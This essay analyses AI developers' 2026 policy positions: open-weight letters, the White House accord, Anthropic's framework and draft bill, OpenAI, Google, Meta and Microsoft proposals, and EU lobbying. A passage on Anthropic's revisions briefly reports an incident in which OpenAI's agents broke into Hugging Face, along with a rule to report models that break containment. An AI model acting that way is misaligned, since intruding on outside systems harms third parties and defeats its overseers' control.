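They also cited a survey of founders connected to Y Combinator, in which nearly half of the responding companies ran most of their live products on open-weight models. The association supplied the figure and nobody has checked it independently, but it would explain the alarm. Suhail Doshi, founder of the start-up Particle, predicted that hundreds of companies would "instantly die" and that the rest would have to pay Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* (2026).

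These companies are mostly customers of AI developers, not rivals. Their letter shows how strongly buyers dislike a rule that would raise the price of something they use, but not what a company that trains frontier models would want. Start-ups showed the same dislike in their campaign against SB 1047.

### "Open Weights and American AI Leadership"

Two days later Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations published a letter with a broader aim. The letter (Nvidia, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026) compares open weights to the open-source software movement of the 1980s. The signatories claim that open weights let organisations build on advanced models without training their own, lower prices through competition, and keep customers from depending on one supplier.

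The signatories of the open-weight letter concede that nobody can recall published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', that outside researchers can find flaws in an open model, and that relying on a few closed models would concentrate the risk of failure. They ask the government to provide more computing power for start-ups and researchers, along with shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defend distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, but accept that unlawful forms deserve a targeted response.

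As Shepard (2026) noted, the letter doesn't mention China or Moonshot. It also doesn't commit signatories to anything. A company could sign it and still support mandatory safety tests, provided it didn't consider them premature.

The table groups the first 25 signatories by what they mainly sell. It also includes examples of later signatories, taken from the list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Meta appears with the open-model developers because of its Llama models, although it had turned to closed models by then.

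| Main business | First 25 signatories | Some later signatories | Interest in open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and computers | Nvidia, Dell | AMD, Intel, Groq | Anyone who runs a model needs hardware |
| Cloud computing | Microsoft, IBM | Amazon, Google, CoreWeave | Customers rent machines to run open models |
| Open models, or a site for sharing them | Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs, Hugging Face, Meta, Mistral, Reflection | Nous Research | Restrictions would hit their main product |
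| Applications and business software | Box, CrowdStrike, Palantir, Perplexity, Replit, ServiceNow, Telnyx | Notion, Workday, Zoom | Cheaper models and a choice of supplier |
| Investment in start-ups, or support for them | American Innovators Network, Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital, Y Combinator | General Catalyst, ARK Invest | Lower costs for the start-ups |
| Access to closed models | None | OpenAI | Open models undercut their prices |
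| Other | Arena, the Linux Foundation, Mariana Minerals, Mozilla | Comcast, Siemens | Varied |

Commercial interest explains why most of the first signatories signed. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, argues that Nvidia needs open models in the long run because OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on its chips. Replit's president told her that the company, which sells coding tools and had no model of its own, wanted the price pressure that Chinese models create. According to *Cui Bono*, Palantir had just announced that it would work with Nvidia to build custom open-weight models for US agencies.

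This fit is weaker evidence for the commercial explanation than it seems. Nearly every technology company benefits from cheap AI models, because it either buys them or sells something that people use with them. The explanation could have failed only among the few companies that open models undercut on price.

### Google, Amazon and OpenAI

Reports conflict on whether Google signed the open-weight letter. On the day of publication, The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* correctly named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the biggest companies missing, since none of them is among the 25 names on Nvidia's copy. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

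The open-weight letter had more than 270 signatories by 3 August, according to the list on Microsoft's website. The list includes Google, Amazon, OpenAI, Cohere and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, but not Anthropic.

Google and Amazon signed late, but their signatures fit the prediction for cloud partners. OpenAI's signature does not fit the prediction for closed-API developers, although OpenAI has published some weights.

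Forlini suggests that OpenAI feared the government would decide which models companies may offer, and so accepted more competition in return for less interference. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told her that the company had worked "very closely with the government" before it released GPT-5.6 Sol. A few weeks earlier, the administration had effectively forced two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market over security concerns.

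But Anthropic had suffered the interference itself, so it had an even better reason to sign. Fear of government intervention alone therefore can't explain which of the two signed.

OpenAI's signature is also weaker evidence because of its timing. By the weekend, the letter was popular and no one expected signatories to do anything. Companies that had not signed were drawing criticism, and signing a vague letter was the easiest way to stop it.

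### Amodei's reply

Critics then turned to Anthropic. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused the company of using safety concerns to defend its business. On 27 July Dario Amodei replied in a post published by Anthropic, saying the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

Amodei called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would address neither of his main fears. The first is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has. It could train a model in secret and give it only to its army, so it makes no difference whether the weights are public. The second fear is misuse, for example in a biological attack. Amodei thinks open weights may well be more dangerous in this respect, since nobody can monitor or withdraw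 them, but people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He admitted that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition.

He proposed three other measures:

- Stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling.
- Deter distillation on an industrial scale, which lets Chinese developers build better models than their supply of chips would otherwise allow.
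- Require safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and exempt less capable ones such as those from start-ups and universities.

Amodei agreed with much of the letter, including its points about access and customers' control. He rejected its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology he expects broad access to help attackers more, because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing and distributing a defence takes years. He wanted tests to settle such questions.

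*Cui Bono* replies that all three measures follow Anthropic's commercial position. This is true of the first two, because limits on chips would hold back the developers of the cheapest substitutes for Claude, and limits on distillation would make Claude harder to imitate. Both measures would also reduce the danger that Amodei describes, so commercial interest and concern about that danger could each explain his support.

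The testing proposal is harder to judge because its commercial effect depends on a detail Amodei left open. If a test measures only how a model behaves on the day of release, open and closed developers would face much the same burden. If the developer must instead show that the model stays safe after strangers have removed its safeguards, few capable open models could pass, while a closed-API developer would hardly need to worry, since strangers can't alter its weights. The second test would effectively ban the most capable open models, but it would also be the right test if he is correct about the danger.

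He probably gave up little by rejecting a ban, so his rejection is weak evidence of his sincerity. His company would have profited from the protection, but the administration had denied that it was planning a ban, and many of the businesses that buy Claude would have been furious with him for supporting one.

Anthropic's refusal to sign the open-weight letter had drawbacks. It put the company on the opposite side from Amazon, which State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) describes as its largest investor, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) portrayed it as at odds with much of its industry. A company that cared only about its image could have signed, as OpenAI did. The refusal is therefore evidence that Anthropic disagreed with the letter's claims about safety, but only mild evidence, because its business interest also favoured refusing.

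### Comparing the two lists

The table shows what each company did. For Alibaba and DeepSeek, absence from a letter about American leadership has no significance.

| Company | Main business | EU code | Letter on 24 July | Letter by 3 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Closed-API | Signed | No | Signed |
| Anthropic | Closed-API | Signed | No | No |
| xAI | Closed-API | Safety chapter only | No | Signed, as SpaceX |
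| Google | Cloud partner | Signed | No | Signed |
| Microsoft | Cloud partner | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Amazon | Cloud partner | Signed | No | Signed |
| Meta | Open-weight in 2025, closed by July 2026 | Refused | Signed | Signed |
| Mistral | Open-weight | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Cohere | Smaller lab | Signed | No | Signed |
| Reflection | Smaller lab, open-weight | No | Signed | Signed |
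| Alibaba, DeepSeek | Open-weight | No | No | No |

The signatures from the letter's first day give some support to the idea that business model matters more when the text is about open weights. Of the ten Western developers in the table, the three best known for open weights (Meta, Mistral and Reflection) all signed that day, along with only one of the other seven. If the four early signatories were drawn at random from the ten, all three would be among them 1 time in 30, the same probability as for the code before the Chinese companies are excluded.

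This result is also fragile because Meta had moved to closed models by July. If Meta counts as a closed developer, as the classification requires, only two open-weight developers remain. The chance that both would be among the first four then rises to 6 in 45, or about 13 per cent. Meta would also be an exception, as a closed developer that helped lead a campaign for open weights. Early signatures may also partly reflect whom the organisers asked first.

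The full list doesn't support the idea. By 3 August, nine of the ten companies had signed the letter, including two of the three the table calls closed-API developers. Business model is a plausible reason for the two prominent refusals, Meta's refusal to sign the code and Anthropic's refusal to sign the letter. But it doesn't explain why Mistral signed the code when Meta wouldn't, or why OpenAI signed the letter when Anthropic wouldn't.

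Eleven of the European code's 21 full signatories also signed the open-weight letter, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. Anthropic did not sign the letter, and the other nine that didn't are mostly small European firms with little reason to join an American campaign. Most large developers evidently saw no conflict between accepting safety duties in Europe and opposing restrictions on open weights in the United States.

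Soon after the letter, the White House left open models out of its framework for AI developers, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). That was what the letter's supporters wanted, at least for the moment, but it is unknown whether the letter influenced the decision.

### The White House accord

If nearly every company signs a text, the signatures can't distinguish between the explanations. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary commitments. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists four commitments: internal controls on dangerous capabilities, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the arrangement.

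Anthropic and OpenAI could both sign the Trump AI accord, even though they had just taken opposite sides on outside evaluations in Massachusetts. No court can enforce the accord, and each company can interpret it in its own way. Although his company had refused a legally backed European code, Mark Zuckerberg reportedly drafted the accord himself (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

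Microsoft's heads and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting, but neither company signed. Of the three cloud partners, only Google signed, so being a cloud partner doesn't seem to explain why the other two did not. Microsoft and Amazon had both signed the more detailed European code, so a general objection to safety commitments is unlikely to be the reason.

The commitments may become more revealing once they have deadlines. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials have since met representatives of the six signatories, who agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Each company will face real trade-offs in choosing how much access to give its auditor.

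## The rules that developers drafted themselves

The rules a company drafts itself show which burdens it accepts and which it would place on others, while signing someone else's text shows only that the company can accept it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all published plans for governing frontier AI between June and August 2026, and Microsoft had published one in 2023. Four questions help in comparing the plans: which developers the rules would cover, what burdens they would place on the company that wrote them, what burdens they would place on its competitors, and who would enforce them.

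### Burdening rivals and lightening one's own load

A company that wants to burden its rivals needs a strict rule that covers them and costs them more than it costs the company, and it will accept some expense to get one. A company that mainly wants weak rules for itself would rather write its own standards, keep audit reports private, make enforcement slow and replace several state laws with one mild federal law, even if its rivals benefit too.

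In the earlier invented example, a law cost every frontier developer $20 million a year, and a large developer could profit from it only by taking sales from many weakened rivals. Suppose the large developer instead persuaded legislators to let each company write its own standards, cutting the cost to $2 million. It would save $18 million a year even if its rivals lost no customers.

A developer may want rules that burden its rivals or rules that lighten its own burden. Both motives are commercial and can harm the public, but only the first fits the capture hypothesis. A developer trying to burden rivals should favor a low threshold for coverage, demanding standards for everyone, and an enforcer able to block a rival's release. A developer seeking relief should favor lenient standards and an enforcer that cannot block releases. Its preferred threshold is hard to predict from this motive,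 because a leading developer can hardly ask for one high enough to exempt itself.

### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June 2026, would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research and development budget above $1 billion.

Anthropic's compute threshold is a tenth of the 10^26 calculations in California's SB 53. If 10^26 calculations cost about $100 million, a model at Anthropic's threshold costs about $10 million, which many start-ups could afford. Small companies are therefore exempt almost entirely because of the financial condition.

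SB 53's financial threshold counts only revenue. Anthropic's would also count research spending, so it would cover a start-up that had raised billions of dollars but had nothing to sell yet. A developer that wanted to burden rivals would have reason to include such a company, which could become a serious competitor. A developer that feared catastrophe would have just as much reason, because a lab doesn't need customers to build a dangerous model.

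Covered developers would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over an AI system, and automated research that makes the other three worse. They would publish a safety framework, a document on each major new model, and a report on their overall risk every six months. They would also have to hire at least one independent evaluator, starting within six months of enactment. The evaluator would see the unredacted reports and the company's most capable models, then publish an opinion on whether the company had judged the risks correctly.

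Anthropic already published much of this material, so it would have less to change than a competitor that publishes little. That gives it a cost advantage, though probably a small one compared with the cost of training. An evaluator who is free to disagree publicly is a risk to any developer, including Anthropic.

The proposed fines may matter more to competitors. They would rise with repeated violations and with global annual revenue. At a hypothetical rate of 1 per cent of revenue, a company with $50 billion in revenue would pay $500 million, while one with $400 billion, mostly from advertising and cloud computing, would pay $4 billion for the same offence. Google and Microsoft would therefore face much larger fines than a company that sells only AI.

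On blocking models, Anthropic offered legislators a menu. An agency could act on any of four grounds:

- the developer had not completed and published the required reports or evaluations;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the reports or the evaluation showed that a model in use posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards.

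The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent abuse, legislators could require the agency to go to court and forbid it from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

Under the framework, Congress should also preempt state law only if the federal regime at least matched the framework's strongest measures, and only on the matters that regime covered. Complying with the federal law would not give a developer immunity under state law. In a summary of the plan, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asked for blocking powers that went beyond "existing proposals in Congress".

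### The leaked draft bill

In October Anthropic turned the framework into a draft bill and sent it to a few congressional offices. Politico obtained a copy, and Anthropic confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating the draft, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the bill would let the Commerce Department stop a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington, and only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Exame (2026) adds that the department would have to explain why a less restrictive measure would not solve the problem.

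The draft's court order requirement is not a retreat from the June plan, which included a court order as one option. But the June plan required a "significant" risk, and the imminent risk required by the draft is much harder to prove. Three of the June plan's four grounds for blocking a model also required no proof of danger, only missing reports or an inadequate evaluation. According to press descriptions of the draft, those failures are no longer reasons to block a model.

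Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent danger within 72 hours. Developers could pay them directly, provided the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, objected that the draft did not require evaluators to be licensed. In comments that Mowshowitz collected, Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

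This omission is hard to reconcile with the capture hypothesis, because lenient evaluators help whichever developer is least careful. If Anthropic hired strict evaluators and a competitor hired lenient ones, Anthropic would pay more than the competitor under the bill it drafted.

The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, pointed out that the draft was weaker than the June framework and in places weaker than existing state laws. He argued that, by Anthropic's own June standard, it should not have displaced any state law. This criticism is hard to answer because Anthropic chose that standard. The draft's weakness also suggests a wish for lighter regulation, since one weak federal law would reduce every developer's obligations.

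### Whether the draft shields Anthropic

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, argued that the bill would leave the public less protected than existing law does. He objected to a clause that seemed meant to stop states from suspending a model's development or use, even to protect their residents from an imminent catastrophe. He also objected that the bill would require the federal judge to consider the harm an order might do to the developer, but not the harm of leaving the model running. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it worried about the government's ability to enforce rules on everyone.

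Exame reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, complained mainly that developers could write their own safety criteria and later relax them. But the group praised the access that evaluators would get. The FRONTIER Act, by comparison, would license evaluators and let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders.

Some of the criticism was overstated. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) claims that the government could not regulate a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. The threshold applies to the new power to block models, and Exame reports that the draft preserves the government's powers under other laws. Business Today, however, reports that the draft would bar every other federal agency from halting a model on its own. If both reports are right, the ban must have exceptions.

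Anthropic had a particular reason to want a high bar. The Straits Times reports that the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026 and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The journalist Kelsey Piper inferred that the company was terrified of a president who could stop it at any moment. Bullock was more sympathetic. He thought that even someone who took safety seriously might weaken these powers if they distrusted the executive branch, because a president who disliked one company could easily abuse them.

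Fear of the government explains the draft better than a wish to hurt competitors, because a high bar would protect OpenAI, Google and Meta just as well. The clause on state powers might even have helped OpenAI most. Mowshowitz notes that eight states were then suing OpenAI and asking a court to stop it from testing advanced models until it had adequate safeguards.

David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, made the opposite complaint. He said that the lower threshold for frontier models could affect much of Silicon Valley and harm start-ups, according to iXBT's *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026). The framework exempts any company with less than $500 million in AI revenue and less than $1 billion in research spending, according to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts. Sacks would have a point if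 compute were the only test. The summary doesn't specify whether the bill includes the same exemption. If it does, the bill would affect only start-ups that reach at least one of those amounts.

### Anthropic's reply and promised revisions

An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the bill represented the proposals in the June framework. Two days later, Anthropic's Anthony Cimino promised to rewrite the preemption clause to match the framework better. He wanted to make clear that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model.

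Cimino defended the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion by saying that it came from California law. Broadband Breakfast reported that the June discussion draft from Obernolte and Trahan used the same figures. But SB 53 uses the threshold to help define which risks a developer must write about, so a high threshold only reduces how much the developer has to write. Anthropic's draft would use it to determine when a judge could stop a dangerous model. Cimino accepted that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" the thresholds.

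He said that courts should be able to block a model as quickly as they can act against urgent workplace or chemical dangers, and that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. Mowshowitz answered that mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should take a model down first and argue about it in court afterwards. The June framework had come close to this for imminent dangers by offering provisional measures that would lapse unless a court upheld them.

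Cimino also pointed to two additions made after the summer's incidents. A judge could halt a lab's internal use of a model as well as its release, and a developer would have to report any model that broke containment and gained access to outside systems. The reporting duty would seem to cover the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Mowshowitz had complained that the thresholds would let such an incident go unreported. He considered the power over internal use a big improvement but still judged the bill weaker overall than the FRONTIER Act.

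Anthropic promised more work on incident reports and on "evaluator shopping", the practice of hiring the least demanding evaluator. It does not seem to have published a revised text. iXBT reported in October that the company had not yet presented a final version, and Baker Botts was still describing the original draft on 5 November.

Anthropic's draft for Congress is also an opening bid in a negotiation. Cimino said that some members have deep reservations about any AI law that doesn't limit regulation at either the state or the federal level, so Anthropic may have included preemption to win their votes. If so, the clause is a poor guide to what the company wants. Mowshowitz thought the opening bid was still revealing, because a company that starts with a compromise will probably end up with less.

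### OpenAI's federal tester without a veto

OpenAI set out its plan in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint dated 2 June, and summarised it a day later in its public policy agenda (2026). The plan would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI, a Commerce Department office, already tests models by agreement with developers.

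The blueprint rules out letting CAISI halt a release, though Pielemeier and colleagues found that OpenAI had not addressed the question. CAISI would recommend changes, and the developer would decide whether to release the model, but it would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed its deadline for lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. Mandatory evaluation would not begin until CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, and the blueprint gives no date for that.

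Large developers would also hire an auditor every year to check whether they had followed the rules, including their own safety frameworks. The blueprint adds periodic technical assessments by CAISI-certified organisations, which are more demanding than the audit. That is surprising from a company that resisted outside evaluations in Massachusetts.

*The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) helps to explain the difference. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argued that states should pass laws that mirror one another and leave highly technical reviews to federal experts, who can see classified information. He published this on 15 July, nine days before the Massachusetts Senate passed its package, so OpenAI's objection in Massachusetts was at least partly about who should evaluate models. That is a reasonable concern, but the federal assessments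 don't exist yet, while the state ones might have started soon. OpenAI also wants Congress to preempt state laws on the same risks once the federal framework is in place.

On liability, the blueprint rejects "blanket safe harbors from responsibility". This position is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's support in the same year for the Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from claims over catastrophes.

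Critics saw OpenAI's request as an attempt to burden small companies. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* argues that a well-resourced lab already does everything OpenAI asked for in September, whereas a smaller one would have to build a department to comply. That argument is weak for audits, which only large developers would have to undergo under the blueprint. Published estimates also suggest that the paperwork is cheap for anyone who can train a frontier model.

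Another part of the blueprint could hurt competitors more. OpenAI wants federal agencies to ban frontier systems from government devices unless they have passed a recognised safety evaluation. The evaluation would cover each system as deployed, including its safeguards. A closed-API developer offers one service that an evaluator can examine. An open-weight model may run in many modified versions on many companies' servers, and each version might need its own evaluation. Chinese developers, whose models are among OpenAI's cheapest competitors, might never get an evaluation. Such a ban has good security reasons behind it, but it is also the clearest advantage the blueprint would give OpenAI over its rivals.

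### Google's industry-funded regulator

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. Google compares it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes binding rules for its members under a federal agency's supervision. Industry would fund FARO, and its board would include both independent directors and industry representatives. Google argues that such a body could pay market salaries, attract experts and keep up with the technology.

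A company would become a member once it had developed a frontier model. At first that would mean a model trained with 10^26 calculations, and later one that passed a test of dangerous capabilities. Membership would have no revenue threshold, so a start-up with one very large model would join on the same terms as Google.

This structure is closer to what Stigler described than Anthropic's or OpenAI's plan is. Established companies would help write the rules that a newcomer must meet before launching a model. The supervising agency's veto would limit abuse only if its officials understood the technology well enough to use that veto.

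Yet the duties Google describes are light. Each developer would write its own safety framework and, before releasing a materially new model, attest to FARO that it had followed the framework. Once a year, an auditor would check whether it had done so, using a predefined set of documents. The company could plan corrections before the auditor finished the report, which would go to FARO in confidence. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, called the audits "voluntary" in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (2026). Rules this mild would do little damage to a rival, but they would spare Google the public criticism that Anthropic's framework would allow an evaluator to make.

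Google expects FARO to adopt technical standards eventually, after which auditors could examine the models themselves. The danger to competitors would come then, because the companies on the board would have had years to shape the standards.

Tech Policy Press published a different objection, that Google was helping to define which harms count as AI problems. Google's proposed capability test covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not loss of control, which Anthropic and OpenAI both include. Google would rely mainly on existing laws, with some amendments, for ordinary chatbots and other everyday uses.

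Google's paper says that the federal government should ultimately lead on national security, but doesn't explicitly call for preemption. It does propose that other countries automatically accept models that FARO has verified, which could let one lenient approval at home replace several stricter ones abroad.

### Meta's case against review before release

Mark Zuckerberg published his essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, on 10 August 2026. He considers concentrated power more dangerous than any of the specific risks that other developers discuss, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). He argues that nobody would be safe if only one person had an AI system that could break into computers, but that if everyone had one, defenders would use it to repair their software. He also warns that a policy that delayed American models by even a month could let foreign developers pull ahead.

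Instead of review before release, he proposes that developers give the government partly trained versions of their models, along with engineers to help fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The Cato Institute (2026) sees this as a more flexible alternative to federal screening that could take up to a month. Early access would give officials more time to prepare cyber defences. But a partly trained model may lack abilities it acquires later, so testing it can't replace testing the finished one.

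This plan includes no outside enforcement. Axios reports that Meta's independent board would approve the company's safety criteria for releases and review whether each release met them. The plan would cost Meta very little and add few costs for competitors, although a lab with a small staff would find it harder to lend engineers.

Meta's commercial position is easier to see in its remarks on training data. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Zuckerberg asked authorities to reconsider their position on distillation. Fortune (2026) adds that he wanted policy to reduce the disadvantages American developers face in obtaining training data, and that Meta's recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Anthropic's framework, by contrast, would create channels for developers to report unauthorised distillation to the government and to one another. This difference is consistent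 with the companies' business interests, since a company that is behind gains from learning from the leaders' models and a leader gains from preventing it.

### Microsoft's licences

Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) asked for more regulation than any of the later plans. Pielemeier and colleagues summarise its main demands. A new regulator would license powerful models before deployment, as well as the data centres used to train them. Developers would give notice of large training runs, cloud companies would have to know their customers, and operators of critical infrastructure would have "safety brakes" to disconnect a misbehaving system.

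Licensing is the kind of control over entry that Stigler described. Microsoft would have needed licences too, but a company with its lawyers and data centres could have got them more easily than a new cloud company. The blueprint therefore fits the capture hypothesis well. But it also fits a sincere belief that powerful models are dangerous, and licensing could both help and hurt a cloud company's business.

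Microsoft's more recent statements are less ambitious. Its president, Brad Smith, has criticised the current patchwork as "regulation without transparent or complete rules", which is compatible with wanting a clear licensing law. But Microsoft also signed the July 2026 letter against premature restrictions on open weights. That position is harder to reconcile with licensing every powerful model, because a regulator would have to decide whether to license models that nobody can recall once their weights are released.

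### Testing the motives on the details

The table applies the four questions to each proposal. Where an author gave no figure, the entries on cost are judgements.

| Proposal | Whom it covers | Cost to the author | Cost to competitors | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework (June 2026) | Developers above 10^25 calculations with $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending | Public outside reviews, fines tied to revenue, a possible block | Higher for those that publish less or have large other businesses; none for small labs | An agency, perhaps only through a court |
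| Anthropic's draft bill (October 2026) | Frontier developers; the financial test may carry over | Reports and paid evaluators; a block is unlikely | Much the same, with relief from state laws for all | The Commerce Department, through a federal judge |
| OpenAI's blueprint and agenda (June 2026) | The most capable models; large developers for audits | Tests and audits, but no block | Possible loss of government sales for unevaluated systems | CAISI tests but cannot block; penalties for breaking the reporting and safety rules |
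| Google's white paper (June 2026) | Anyone with a frontier model, at first 10^26 calculations | Confidential audits of its own procedures | Light at first, with no exemption for small labs | An industry-funded body under a federal agency |
| Meta's essay (August 2026) | Companies developing frontier AI | Early access and engineers' time | The same, but harder for a small staff | No outside body; Meta's own board reviews its releases |
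| Microsoft's blueprint (2023) | Powerful models and the data centres that train them | Licences | Licences that newcomers may struggle to get | A new regulator |

Anthropic's financial threshold exempts nearly all the small rivals that a strict law might have weakened. This counts against the capture hypothesis, as does OpenAI's limit on who needs an audit. Only Google and Microsoft proposed structures that could readily keep newcomers out, and Google's would not do so at first because the duties it imposed were too mild.

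The desire for lighter duties explains more of the wording. Each of the four 2026 plans is most lenient on the issue where its developer is most vulnerable. Anthropic, which the administration had forced to suspend its models, wanted the executive branch to have to go through a judge. OpenAI was facing technical reviews in Massachusetts and wanted to keep states out of them. Google would keep audit reports confidential, and Meta, which was trying to catch up, would accept no delay. These matches are suggestive, but an analyst looking for a self-serving clause in a long policy document will usually find one.

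Business model explains less, because Anthropic and OpenAI sell the same kind of product but propose different rules. Anthropic would let the government block a model, though only in extreme cases, and OpenAI would not. OpenAI's proposal is stricter on testing. It would require a government laboratory to evaluate every leading model once the laboratory is ready, whereas Anthropic's draft relies on evaluators whom the developers choose and pay.

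## Lobbying and election spending

A policy blueprint costs almost nothing to publish, and a company can ask for something different in private. Wei and colleagues warned that many AI companies do this. The documents companies sent to officials and the money they spent on politics are two ways to check their public positions. The most revealing documents come from Brussels.

### What companies asked for in the EU AI Act

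In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license the most capable models. A month later the journalist Billy Perrigo reported in *TIME* that OpenAI had privately asked European officials for lighter rules. Perrigo got OpenAI's papers from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. The main document dates from September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT.

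The draft AI Act reserved its heaviest duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring or policing, and some legislators wanted to put general-purpose models in the same category. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. On this view, most of the duties would fall on the company that uses a model to screen job applicants, not the company that trained it. Microsoft and Google made much the same argument.

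OpenAI's two requests don't flatly contradict each other, because Altman wanted licences for models above some level of capability, and a person can sincerely think that GPT-3 was harmless but that much stronger models won't be. However, the licensing agency was only an idea, while the high-risk duties were in a bill that was likely to become law and would have applied to products OpenAI was already selling. In May 2023 Altman also said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but he took this back within days.

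The capture hypothesis explains OpenAI's request poorly. A high-risk label would have burdened every developer of general-purpose models, so a company that wanted to hurt its smaller competitors had some reason to welcome it. OpenAI seems to have wanted lighter duties for itself.

Mistral and Aleph Alpha joined the lobbying over the EU's AI Act late in 2023. Mistral was a few months old, but its advisers included Cédric O, a former French digital minister who also owned shares in it. Arthur Mensch, its chief executive, argued that the law should regulate uses of AI, not the underlying models. Aleph Alpha made a similar case in Germany. In November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper that opposed binding rules for these models and proposed codes of conduct, at first without penalties.

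The evidence that the two companies caused this is circumstantial, since both governments already wanted a European competitor to OpenAI. Still, the episode fits Stigler's observation that small firms can have more influence in politics than in the market.

The final Act, which negotiators agreed in December 2023, gave each side part of what it wanted. A general-purpose model doesn't count as high-risk merely because people could use it in risky ways, which was OpenAI's main point. But developers of such models have binding duties, which the French and German governments had resisted. Besides the documentation and copyright duties that the code of practice covers, they must publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses a systemic risk, so its developer also has the safety duties in the code's third chapter. Free open-weight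 models are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless they pose a systemic risk.

In 2023 hardly any models except the largest American ones exceeded that threshold, so the result suited Mistral better than OpenAI. A closed-API developer, two cloud partners, an open-weight developer and a smaller lab had all asked for lighter duties on models. Their business models affected how much relief they wanted more than whether they wanted any. Anthropic was not among the companies whose lobbying came to light, but it was much smaller then.

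### Federal lobbying totals

No comparable set of documents exists for Washington. American law requires companies to report every quarter how much they spend lobbying Congress and federal agencies, and which subjects they lobby on.

The table's 2025 figures for the five largest spenders are Bloomberg's, as reported in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. OpenAI's figure comes from Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, and Anthropic's from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The last column is the sum of quarterly figures from Issue One, Tech Oversight Project, Quartz (2026) and two Axios articles, the one cited above and *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

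| Company | Main business | 2025 ($ million) | First half of 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Open-weight, later closed | 26.3 | 13.1 |
| Amazon | Cloud partner | 17.9 | 8.8 |
| Google | Cloud partner | 13.1 | 6.5 |
| Microsoft | Cloud partner | 9.4 | 5.3 |
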